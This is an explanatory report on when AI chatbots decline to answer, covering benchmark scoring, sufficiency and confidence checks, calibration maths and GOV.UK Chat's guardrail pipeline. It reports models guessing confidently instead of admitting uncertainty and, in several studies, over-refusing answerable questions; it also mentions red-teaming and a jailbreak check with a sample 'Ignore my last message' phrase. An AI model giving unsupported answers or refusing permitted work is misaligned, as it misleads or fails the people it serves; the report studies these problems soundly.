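*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, tested whether different grading would favour more cautious systems. The researchers added a simple precaution to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined if they did not.

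With ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but also reduced accuracy in all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the team stated the scoring rule in each question, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the precaution improved every model's score at every threshold. The result at 0 is less impressive because the team used a different precaution there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined.

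Without the precaution, the models declined more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. The experiment shows which systems would rank higher on a new scoreboard, but nobody trained a model under the new rules, so it doesn't show how much developers would change in response.

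Other researchers have found that models hardly respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models still very rarely declined, and as the penalty rose, their average scores soon fell below what a model would earn by always declining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports similar losses on difficult questions. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference to their behaviour.

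The wording of the rules may explain some of the disagreement. The *Nature* team mainly offered partial credit for declining, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which models responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. But a small check by the *Nature* team suggested that penalties worked about as well. The type of question probably matters too. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and models may detect gaps in their knowledge more easily than mistakes in their reasoning.

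Models respond only weakly to being told a test's rules, which suggests that guessing is a habit they learned in training rather than a strategy they work out for each test. A developer could instead build the same penalty into the training reward. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to teach one model to follow any threshold, which failed because training across the full range of thresholds was too noisy.

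### Objections to the scoring account

Models whose developers faced the same scoreboards have behaved very differently. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reproduces SimpleQA results from 2024, and some of them appear here with new scores.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9% | 8.6% | 90.5% | −81.9 | −172.4 |
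| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| o1-mini | 28.5% | 8.1% | 63.4% | −55.3 | −118.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both knew very few of the answers, but GPT-4o-mini declined less than 1% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined about 75%. Current models also vary widely in how often they decline on AA-Omniscience. Accuracy grading may push every developer towards models that guess, but developers still have a great deal of choice over how often their models decline.

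Ravikumar considers the related objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made their models better at declining through training for honesty, without waiting for new benchmarks. Ravikumar replies that other training still has the opposite effect. AbstentionBench found that reasoning training made models worse at declining. Ravikumar also cites a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics, which rewarded right answers but not declining, made models more likely to call software tools they did not have.

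This reply is only partly convincing. Reasoning does not always make models decline less often. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview declined more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Ravikumar also argues that honesty training helps only when a model recognises its own uncertainty, and that new benchmarks are needed for cases where it is wrongly sure. Ravikumar says this conjecture still needs testing.

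Some scoreboards now penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each one, and only three of the 36 models in its 2025 launch paper scored above zero, according to Ravikumar. The most accurate model on the current list scores 67. However, newer models know more, so scores could have risen without any change in how readily models guess.

The penalty is also hard to choose. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet has the best score of the eight models in Ravikumar's full table, although it got only 5.7% of the questions right, and a model that declined every question would beat all eight. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that buyers can use the one that matches the harm an error would do in their own service. The proposal covers only questions with short answers that are either right or wrong. A citizen's question often needs an answer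 of several sentences, which may get the eligibility rule right and the deadline wrong.

### Training on human preferences

Many developers also train models on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that the second model rates highly.

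If the people comparing replies cannot check the facts, they may prefer the fuller and more confident one. Someone who did not know that Scotland has its own payment might well prefer clear instructions for claiming the maternity grant to a reply saying that the chatbot could not confirm whether the grant covers Glasgow. Training on that preference would then make the chatbot more likely to give the wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* warns that this training can treat declining as unhelpful.

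The evidence for this effect is limited. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. The training may have taught GPT-4 to sound too sure, but the charts don't measure how often it declined or separate the effect of human preferences from that of other rewards. WildBench's grading instructions are also suggestive, but they guide a model judge and don't record what people prefer.

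However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced some false answers, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In the Tülu models, early training stages, including preference training, mostly made the models better at declining, except on questions with missing context. Preference training may therefore do the most harm on questions that leave out a personal fact, which citizens often ask.

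### The commercial explanation

Majithia and colleagues offer another reason why chatbots seldom decline. They argue that declining means admitting fallibility, which "may put business interests at risk" in a competitive industry. They introduce this argument by citing *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024).

Bastounis and colleagues prove a limit on what computers can do. One of their examples is choosing the lengths of two chemotherapy treatments so that a patient receives the full dose in the shortest time. For some collections of such problems, a program can always be right if each problem comes in one fixed wording, but any program that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. A program that accepts every wording and is never wrong must therefore sometimes reply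 "I don't know". They show that such a program exists. It works for a set time, then either gives an answer with a proof or says that it doesn't know.

The proof supports letting machines decline, but it does not explain why companies might discourage them from doing so. The paper's main text and methods do not discuss companies or competition. The different wordings in the proof can include computer programs that describe a number, so the result does not predict how often a chatbot will get a reworded question about benefits wrong.

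The commercial explanation is still plausible, but it remains a guess. If buyers choose models by accuracy, a company that lets its model decline more often may lose sales. But companies can also profit from a reputation for caution. OpenAI presented the 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini as part of an improvement, and press coverage of Gemini 4 Carbon highlighted its low hallucination rate. Better evidence would come from companies' records of why they chose one version of a model over another, or from experiments on whether users abandon a chatbot that declines more often.

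### Instructions and targets

A department that buys a model can make guessing more or less likely through its own instructions. An instruction to answer every question concisely, like the one in CitizenQuery-UK, gives the model no reason to decline. Permission to decline can have a large effect, and sometimes makes a model decline too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which telling Llama-3-8B that it could say "I don't know" sharply reduced the share of questions it answered. In another, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when its instructions set a threshold of only 10%. The review also lists evidence that an instruction to decline can matter more than the size of the penalty. A department therefore cannot assume that a model will follow the threshold in its instructions, and needs to test the model with the exact wording it will use.

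Targets can undo careful instructions. A target for the number of questions handled is worse than accuracy grading because it gives a wrong answer the same credit as a right one. Public bodies already judge some human advisers in a similar way. The Canada Revenue Agency, for example, gave speed and punctuality far more weight than accuracy when it scored its phone agents. If the manager of the 100-question service had a target for questions handled, the easiest way to meet it would be to stop the service from declining. The public would then receive 8 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones.

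## Making a model decline when it should

The cheapest way to make a service decline more often is to rewrite its instructions, so a builder would normally start there.

### Instructions

A typical instruction permits the model to decline and restricts it to the text the search supplied. In Singapore's PolicyBench test, such an instruction greatly reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers but did little to make it decline the right questions.

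Smaller models often ignore an instruction to decline. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 questions with enough text to answer them and 300 without. The models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of the questions that lacked enough text. The two models that answered the fewest of these, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, also refused 18% and 27% of the questions that had enough text.

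In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different passages, and tested whether permission to decline changed how often they answered. When none of the passages contained the answer, models with permission answered at most 1% of the questions. When Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, compared with 58.2% without permission. With good passages, permission reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

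The two studies differ on missing text because they removed different amounts of it. Setiawan removed every passage that held the answer, while Chen and colleagues often removed one necessary piece and left most of the evidence in place, which makes the gap harder to notice. Benefits questions often involve this harder kind of gap, because a page may give the income rule but not the exception for Scotland.

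Restricting the model to the supplied text is the stronger half of the instruction. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested it in *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, whose dated pages show when each fact first appeared. The unanswerable questions are about features added to the game after the date of the documents. When strictly instructed to use only the text, models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When they could also use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

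Much of that extra declining came from models following their instructions. They received one passage per question, and for answerable questions it was the right passage only 46% of the time. Under a strict instruction, a model declines when the search fails to find the right passage. Strictness is still the safer choice for most public services, because a model's memory may hold last year's rates, but it makes the quality of the search much more important.

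Letting a model search more can also make it less likely to decline when it should. In the main DeclineCraft test, giving models five passages instead of no documents raised the average share of unanswerable questions they properly declined from 17.1% to 56.4%. Their average accuracy score on answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. Letting them request up to two more rounds of searching barely changed accuracy, at 69.3%, but cut proper declines to 46.4%. One question was about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which was missing from the documents. GPT-OSS 120B declined after one search, but after more searching it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. A benefits chatbot could make the same mistake if it kept searching for a Scottish payment, found an English one and treated them as the same.

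Models also differ in how often they decline questions even when they have enough text to answer them. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined 25.9% of such questions and GPT-4.1 declined 8.3%.

### Checking whether the text is enough

A builder can add a separate check that the retrieved text is sufficient, instead of relying on the model to notice a gap. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) defines text as sufficient if it contains the information needed to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, a passage telling people in Scotland to apply for the Pregnancy and Baby Payment instead of the maternity grant is sufficient for "Can I claim the grant in Glasgow?" It is relevant to "How much will I get?" but not sufficient to answer it.

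The check needs only the question and the text, so a live service can run it without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro run the check with written instructions and one example, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases.

Their results also suggest that insufficient text can be worse than none. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the research, reports that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those for which the search had failed, which were probably harder. But models also declined less often when they had text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it.

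In DeclineCraft, by contrast, retrieval made models decline more of the unanswerable questions in 38 of 40 set-ups. The results differ because the questions used by Joren and colleagues all had answers, so models declined less partly because retrieval gave them the information they needed. Both studies still found that models often answer from text that does not support an answer.

The simplest way to use the check is to have the model decline whenever the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against this because the leading models they tested were right 35% to 62% of the time even with insufficient text. Some of these correct answers came from the models' training, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The researchers instead used a formula that combines the check with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong. This raised the share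 of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model, but made no difference for Gemma on one difficult set of questions.

A public service has more reason to use the simple rule of declining when the official text does not support an answer. The person cannot check an unsupported answer against the source, and the service has no basis for giving it. Losing some correct guesses may be acceptable.

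Chen and colleagues built a check called RINSE that takes about 0.04 seconds per question to judge whether the passages are sufficient to answer it. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model's internal response to the passages resembles its response to sufficient ones. In matched pairs of cases, one with enough text and one without, RINSE scored the sufficient case higher 83.7% of the time. A frontier model using the instructions from *Sufficient Context* did so 78.4% of the time, with ties counted as half.

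RINSE ranks questions well, but as a filter it still lets many unsupported answers through. With RINSE in front of them, the 12 small models answered 51.1% of the questions that lacked enough text, down from 63.6%. They also answered fewer of the questions that had enough text, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. If 100 of every 1,000 questions lacked sufficient text, the filter would stop about 12 unsupported answers and lose about 70 supported ones. Using it makes sense only if unsupported answers are very harmful or the fallback is good.

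A sufficiency check also does not test whether the text is true. The definition is meant to include text that supports a wrong answer, so an expired page can pass. Setiawan tried to catch such cases by also asking the models each question without any documents, and having them decline if they confidently gave a different answer. This cut answers based on misleading text from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of questions with good text.

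This conflict check has another flaw for public services, because what the model learned in training is often older than the page. If the model learned £767.50 for the Scottish payment, its answer would conflict with the page that correctly gives £796.65, and the service would decline to give the right figure. Removing expired pages from the document store is a better defence.

### Measuring the model's confidence

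A model given the right page can still misread it. A service can try to catch such errors by estimating how confident the model is in its answer.

One estimate of a model's confidence in an answer comes from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, so developers usually adjust for length. The more serious problem is that these probabilities also measure uncertainty about wording. "Until the baby is six months old" and "up to six months after the birth" mean the same, but each gets only part of the probability.

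Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. The builder can request a percentage, or show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Asking for a percentage works with any chatbot, but the number is useful only if the model is well calibrated.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a score that ignores differences in wording. The system generates ten answers. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. Finally, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

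*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ is the sum over all groups. Suppose the woman in Glasgow asks how long after the birth she can apply for the Scottish payment.

| Meaning of the answer | Answers out of ten | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Until the baby is six months old | 7 | 0.25 |
| Until the baby's first birthday | 2 | 0.32 |
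| Until the baby is three months old | 1 | 0.23 |
| Total (*H*) | 10 | 0.80 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. The service declines when the entropy is above a chosen cut-off.

Farquhar and colleagues compared these signals by measuring how often each one rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, the "True" method 0.70, and token probabilities 0.69. The models tested date from 2023, and the "True" method improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller now.

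Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not those that the model repeats, which is a problem for public services. A model that learned the old rate for the Scottish payment may answer £767.50 ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. The grouping of answers can also be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the system treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the reply.

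Confidence cannot replace a sufficiency check either. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that judge a generated answer, including semantic entropy, on questions about invented news, which no model could have memorised. The methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52 at telling sufficient from insufficient text, barely better than chance. The model used was small, but it stayed confident in answers that the text did not support.

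A builder with enough graded answers can train a separate component to predict whether an answer is right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* On a set of trivia questions, the model answered 30.9% of them with this component, compared with 20.2% when using a cut-off on its own calibrated confidence. The error rate among the answers given also fell, from 23.0% to 14.5%. The gains were not equally reliable on every set of questions.

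### Setting the cut-off

All these scores need a cut-off, which can't be chosen from the score alone. An entropy of 0.8 might mean a 5% chance of error in one service and 30% in another. The builder has to measure the error rate by grading answers to questions like those the service will receive, using the service's own documents. How much error is acceptable depends on how much harm wrong answers do compared with missing ones.

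A quick calculation shows whether the target is realistic. If a model would get a share *μ* of all questions wrong, and no more than a share *α* of its given answers may be wrong, it must decline at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of the questions, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows in a more general form. With 20% errors and a target of 5%, the minimum is 15.8%. Reaching it would require declining only wrong answers. The model with useful but imperfect scores in the earlier risk-coverage table had to decline 40% to meet the same target.

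Suppose the builder grades answers to 500 questions. At a certain cut-off the service answers 300 of them and gets 6 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The true rate could be higher, because 300 answers are only a sample. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3.9%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain six or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The builder can therefore claim to meet a target of 4%, but not one of 3%, which would allow at most three errors in 300. A target of 1% would require 299 answers with no errors.

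*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a rule of this type, which calculates the upper limit at different cut-offs and chooses the loosest one that meets the target. Each additional cut-off tested makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If 20 cut-offs all missed the target, each had a 5% chance of passing anyway, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The tests use the same questions, so they are not independent, but the chance would usually still be well above 5%.

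The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, each test may pass by luck only 0.25% of the time, and the upper limit for 6 errors in 300 rises from 3.9% to about 5.5%. The cut-off would then miss a 5% error target that it had seemed to meet. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Learn then Test, a method that builds in a correction for multiple tests. A builder with plenty of questions can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off on one half of them and testing only that cut-off on the other half.

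Conformal methods offer another type of guarantee. They use graded examples to limit future errors, without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. Their original form produces a set of possible answers that usually includes the right one, which is little help to someone who needs to know whether they can claim a grant. Conformal risk control, which *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies to declining, instead limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer.

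In the example, the model answered 6 of the 500 questions wrongly. The method adds one imaginary error to allow for the next question, which gives 7/501, or 1.4%, so the cut-off would meet a target of 1.5%. Loosening the cut-off can only add wrong answers, so the method needs no correction for trying many cut-offs.

The guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples of graded questions, not with 95% confidence for the builder's particular sample. Every decline also counts as harmless, so a service that answered only 12 of the 500 questions and got 6 of those wrong would have the same 1.4%. Other methods, including COIN and LEC, control the error rate among the answers given. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reviews both.

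All of these guarantees depend on future questions resembling the graded ones. Conformal methods require the two sets to be "exchangeable", meaning that every ordering of the combined questions is equally likely. That stops being true when benefit rates change in April, a new scheme brings new questions or the supplier updates the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its cut-offs on graded questions, but for this reason does not claim a conformal guarantee. After each major change, a department can suspend answers on the affected subject until it has graded a fresh sample.

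A guarantee for the whole service can also hide a high error rate in one part of it. Suppose 270 of the 300 answers were about England and included 3 errors, while the other 30 were about Scotland and also included 3. The observed error rate is 2% overall but 10% for Scotland, where the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%.

### Training a model to decline

If these methods aren't enough, a builder can retrain the model, most obviously on examples in which the right response is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this with a small Mistral model and 2,000 questions, each with retrieved text. These are the results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

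| Version of the model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on right answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for a random fifth | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for a fifth, all with insufficient text | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Every version declined to answer less often after training than before, including those trained on 400 examples of declining. The examples may have taught the model mainly to give short, direct answers.

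Other training has the opposite effect. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on examples of declining refused too many questions they could answer. They also report conflicting evidence on whether learning when to decline carries over to new subjects. Thakur and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained specifically to decline.

| Model | Unanswerable questions properly declined | Answerable questions attempted |
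|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Abstain-R1's starting model, with the same prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 95.7% |

Before training, Trust-Align's starting model properly declined only 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. After training, it refused more than half of the answerable ones, and its accuracy score on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Trust-Align trains models to rely only on the documents, whereas this test also allowed answers from memory. This difference explains only some of the refusals, because the five supplied passages included the right one for 91% of the answerable questions.

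Abstain-R1 started from the same model as Trust-Align 3B. Its prompt alone raised proper declines from 35.7% to 75.7%, and training added another 12 points. The general-purpose models in the last two rows did as well or nearly as well while attempting more answerable questions, though Gemma may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to check the benchmark's questions. A department would probably gain more from choosing a better model and prompt than from training a small model to decline.

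Reinforcement learning replaces examples with rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a decline *r*, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + *r*)/2, by the same reasoning as for penalties in benchmarks. In theory, the developer can set any threshold by changing *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward gives direct and effective control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

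*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found much less control. With *r* at −1, the trained models answered nearly everything. Coverage fell sharply when *r* was raised to −0.9, although that setting should have made them decline only questions they had less than a 5% chance of getting right. Raising *r* further, up to 0, did not make the models steadily more cautious. Terven and colleagues also found no consistent gain from the reinforcement learning they tried, though a separate component in the same study did better.

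*Honesty over Accuracy* trains a separate model for each penalty instead of one adjustable model. A department could choose the one that suits its costs, but would have to repeat the training whenever it changed the underlying model. Chen and colleagues add that such training mostly teaches a model to recognize which facts it has memorized, not whether the documents support an answer, and that later training can undo the effect.

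### Asking for the missing fact

When a question lacks a detail about the user, such as a charity's legal form, the service can often ask for it instead of refusing. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that can answer, ask or decline, and must explain why when it declines. The system separates gaps that the person can fill from those they can't, such as a topic missing from the documents.

To ask good questions, the service needs a list of the facts each rule depends on, and it should ask first for the one that could settle the matter. For example, once a woman asking about the maternity grant says she lives in Scotland, the service does not need to ask about her children or benefits.

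When a question leaves out a fact, the system can draft an answer for each possible value of that fact and compare them. If the answers agree, the fact doesn't matter and the system can reply without asking for it. If there are two different answers, it may be quicker to give both and say when each applies than to make the person type another message. Asking is most useful when there are many possible answers and the person is likely to know the missing fact.

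Confidence scores are a poor way to find these gaps. If a model always answers as though the person lives in England, its repeated answers will agree and it will appear certain.

### Answering only what the text supports

A service can also withhold part of an answer, and semantic entropy can help it decide which part. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, and generated three new answers to each question. If those answers disagreed with one another or with the claim, the claim was doubtful.

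The service can then delete a doubtful claim or make it less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) takes the second approach and uses a sample of graded claims to set the confidence cut-off. The error rate stayed close to the chosen target across repeated trials.

If a model replaces "apply before the baby is six months old" with "there is a deadline after the birth", it removes a possible error but also removes what the parent needs to know. The vaguer version is useful only with a link to the date. Deleting a claim can even make the rest of an answer false, as when "You can get the grant if you receive Universal Credit" appears without the exception for Scotland. The system should therefore keep each rule with its conditions, and withhold both if it is unsure of either.

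A partial answer also has to be clear about what it leaves out, and must not go on to guess at it.

### Matching the method to the question

A service needs particular care with premises that seem false, because it can end up correcting a person who is right. Thakur and colleagues asked models about copper horse armour, an item newer than the documents, and Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. Models made such unsupported denials in 32.4% of their responses to unanswerable questions when they had no documents, and in 13.8% when they had one search. A service could likewise tell someone that a benefit ministers announced last week doesn't exist. It should correct a premise only when a document contradicts it. If the documents don't mention the premise, the service should explain that it can't confirm it.

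| Reason to decline | Most suitable method | Method likely to miss it | Better reply than a flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents lack the answer | Sufficiency check | Confidence scores | Answer the supported part and link to the right source |
| The person left out a fact | List of the facts each rule needs | Repeated answers | Ask for the fact |
| The question has a false premise | Separate search for the premise | Instructions alone | Correct it if a document contradicts it |
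| The rule is out of date | Dated documents and removal of expired pages | Sufficiency check and repeated answers | Link to the current page |
| The model may have misread the text | Semantic entropy with a tested cut-off | Sufficiency check | Quote or link to the passage |

A service will receive all of these kinds of question, so it will probably need several methods. However, their needless refusals add up. In the test of RINSE, the filter removed about 9% of the answers that models gave when they had enough text. If a confidence check then removed 10% of the remaining answers, the service would lose about 18% in total. Before adding a check, the builder should measure how many errors it catches that the existing checks miss, and how many good answers it removes that they let through.

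## A government service that declines: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat runs several checks on every question and can decline to answer at any of them. Suppose the pregnant woman in Glasgow signs in to the GOV.UK app and types "Can I get the Sure Start Maternity Grant?" The Government Digital Service's transparency record for the chatbot, published in October 2025, and its later technical posts together describe what would happen to her question.

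### From question to answer

The software first scans the question for anything that looks like personal data, such as an email address, a phone number or 16 digits in a row. If it finds any, it rejects the whole question and tells the user. The scan looks for fixed patterns and ignores context. Someone who added their phone number in the hope of a call back would only have to retype the question without it. But the scan would probably also reject a question about whether a number that had just rung the user belonged to HMRC. It would probably reject a question containing a 16-digit reference from an official letter too, because the reference would look like a card number.

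A language model then checks whether the question is a "jailbreak", an attempt to trick the system into producing something its designers have forbidden. The model returns only a pass or a fail, according to the Government Digital Service's developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

Next, in a step the Government Digital Service calls question routing, a model identifies what the user wants and chooses a response from a fixed set of strategies. The router separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that published guidance can answer. The woman asked about a published rule, so her question should go on to the search. If someone asked "Should I claim the grant now or after the birth?", the router might classify the question as a request for advice, although the guidance gives the first and last dates for claiming.

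The search covers about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, according to the transparency record, though the government now puts the number at 80,000. The team leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. Software splits the remaining pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages. Another model converts each passage, and the user's question, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search finds the closest matches and then favours current and authoritative types of document. The index updates whenever someone publishes or edits a page, so it should contain an old benefit rate only if the page itself is out of date.

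The index does not include HMRC's manuals, the detailed guidance that HMRC writes for its staff and also publishes. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) warns that the chatbot may therefore be unsuitable for more complex questions. It may lack the information to answer a difficult tax question even when that information is elsewhere on GOV.UK.

The model then writes an answer, and is instructed to use only the retrieved passages and cite them. If the passages contain only part of what the user needs, it should give a partial answer and point to the most relevant guidance. It should therefore tell the woman in Glasgow that the answer is no and link to the Scottish payment.

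Finally, another language model call checks the draft against a numbered list of rules. It returns "False" if the draft breaks no rules, or "True" with the numbers of any it breaks. The rules cover things such as personal information, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. According to the transparency record, the check also looks for other kinds of advice and for problems with language, tone and quality. The user sees the draft only if it passes.

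| Stage | Why the service may decline | A reasonable question it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-data check | The text resembles a phone number, email address or card number | Does this phone number belong to HMRC? |
| Jailbreak check | The question looks like an attempt to trick the system | Ignore my last message. When is my tax return due? |
| Router | The question seems off topic, ambiguous or a request for advice | Should I claim the grant now or after the birth? |
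| Search and generation | The passages do not contain the answer | A tax question that only HMRC's manuals answer |
| Answer check | The draft seems to break a rule, for example by giving advice | How can I reduce inheritance tax on my estate? |

Most of these checks respond to the type of question or the wording of the answer. Only the search-and-generation stage declines when the guidance lacks an answer. The public descriptions do not mention a confidence threshold or a final check of each claim in the draft against its source page. An incorrect draft could therefore pass if it is polite and impersonal.

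The checks also take time. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in the version the Government Digital Service described in March 2026. Users liked a trial that showed the start of an answer before the rest was ready, but the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails to offer this, because the answer check works only on a finished draft.

### From prototype to launch

The July 2023 prototype sometimes failed to answer for reasons unrelated to the question. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and processed each GOV.UK page whole, and the Government Digital Service reported that some pages were too long for the model. Dividing pages into passages solved the problem.

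The team tested the prototype in five phases. The first three took place inside government, the fourth involved a dozen users, and the team invited 1,000 users to the fifth. Experts found the answers too inaccurate for GOV.UK. The model made things up in only a few cases, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, which was a good reason to sort questions before answering them.

In February 2024 the government decided to rebuild the prototype for a public pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024). Colleagues then red-teamed the system, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. They got problematic answers that the team did not believe better instructions could prevent, so the team added the check on finished answers.

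The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records the team's choices from July 2024. The team used one model call to check an answer against all the rules. A separate call for each rule would have been more transparent, but slower and more expensive, and training a special model would have needed a large set of examples. The team also chose a single refusal message, which did not tell users which rule the answer had broken. It thought the most important error to watch for was a false positive, in which the check blocks a harmless answer. It was more willing to let some inappropriate answers through because the pilot was closed. The record gives no false-positive rate, and the team does not seem to have published one since.

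The web pilot began in November 2024 with links on selected GOV.UK pages for businesses and a waiting list for access. By then the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Because of how some people phrased their questions, the chatbot could not answer them with confidence, and some of these people got no answer. The team responded by having the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous.

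The team also moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. It had tried a range of models, including open-source ones, and chose the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. For the app pilot in October 2025, the chatbot used Claude Sonnet 4.

GOV.UK Chat became available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and the government announced it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). By then the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

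### What the pilots measured

The two pilots differed in size and in who took part.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| How people joined | Links on business pages, with a waiting list | A test version of the iPhone app, for four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

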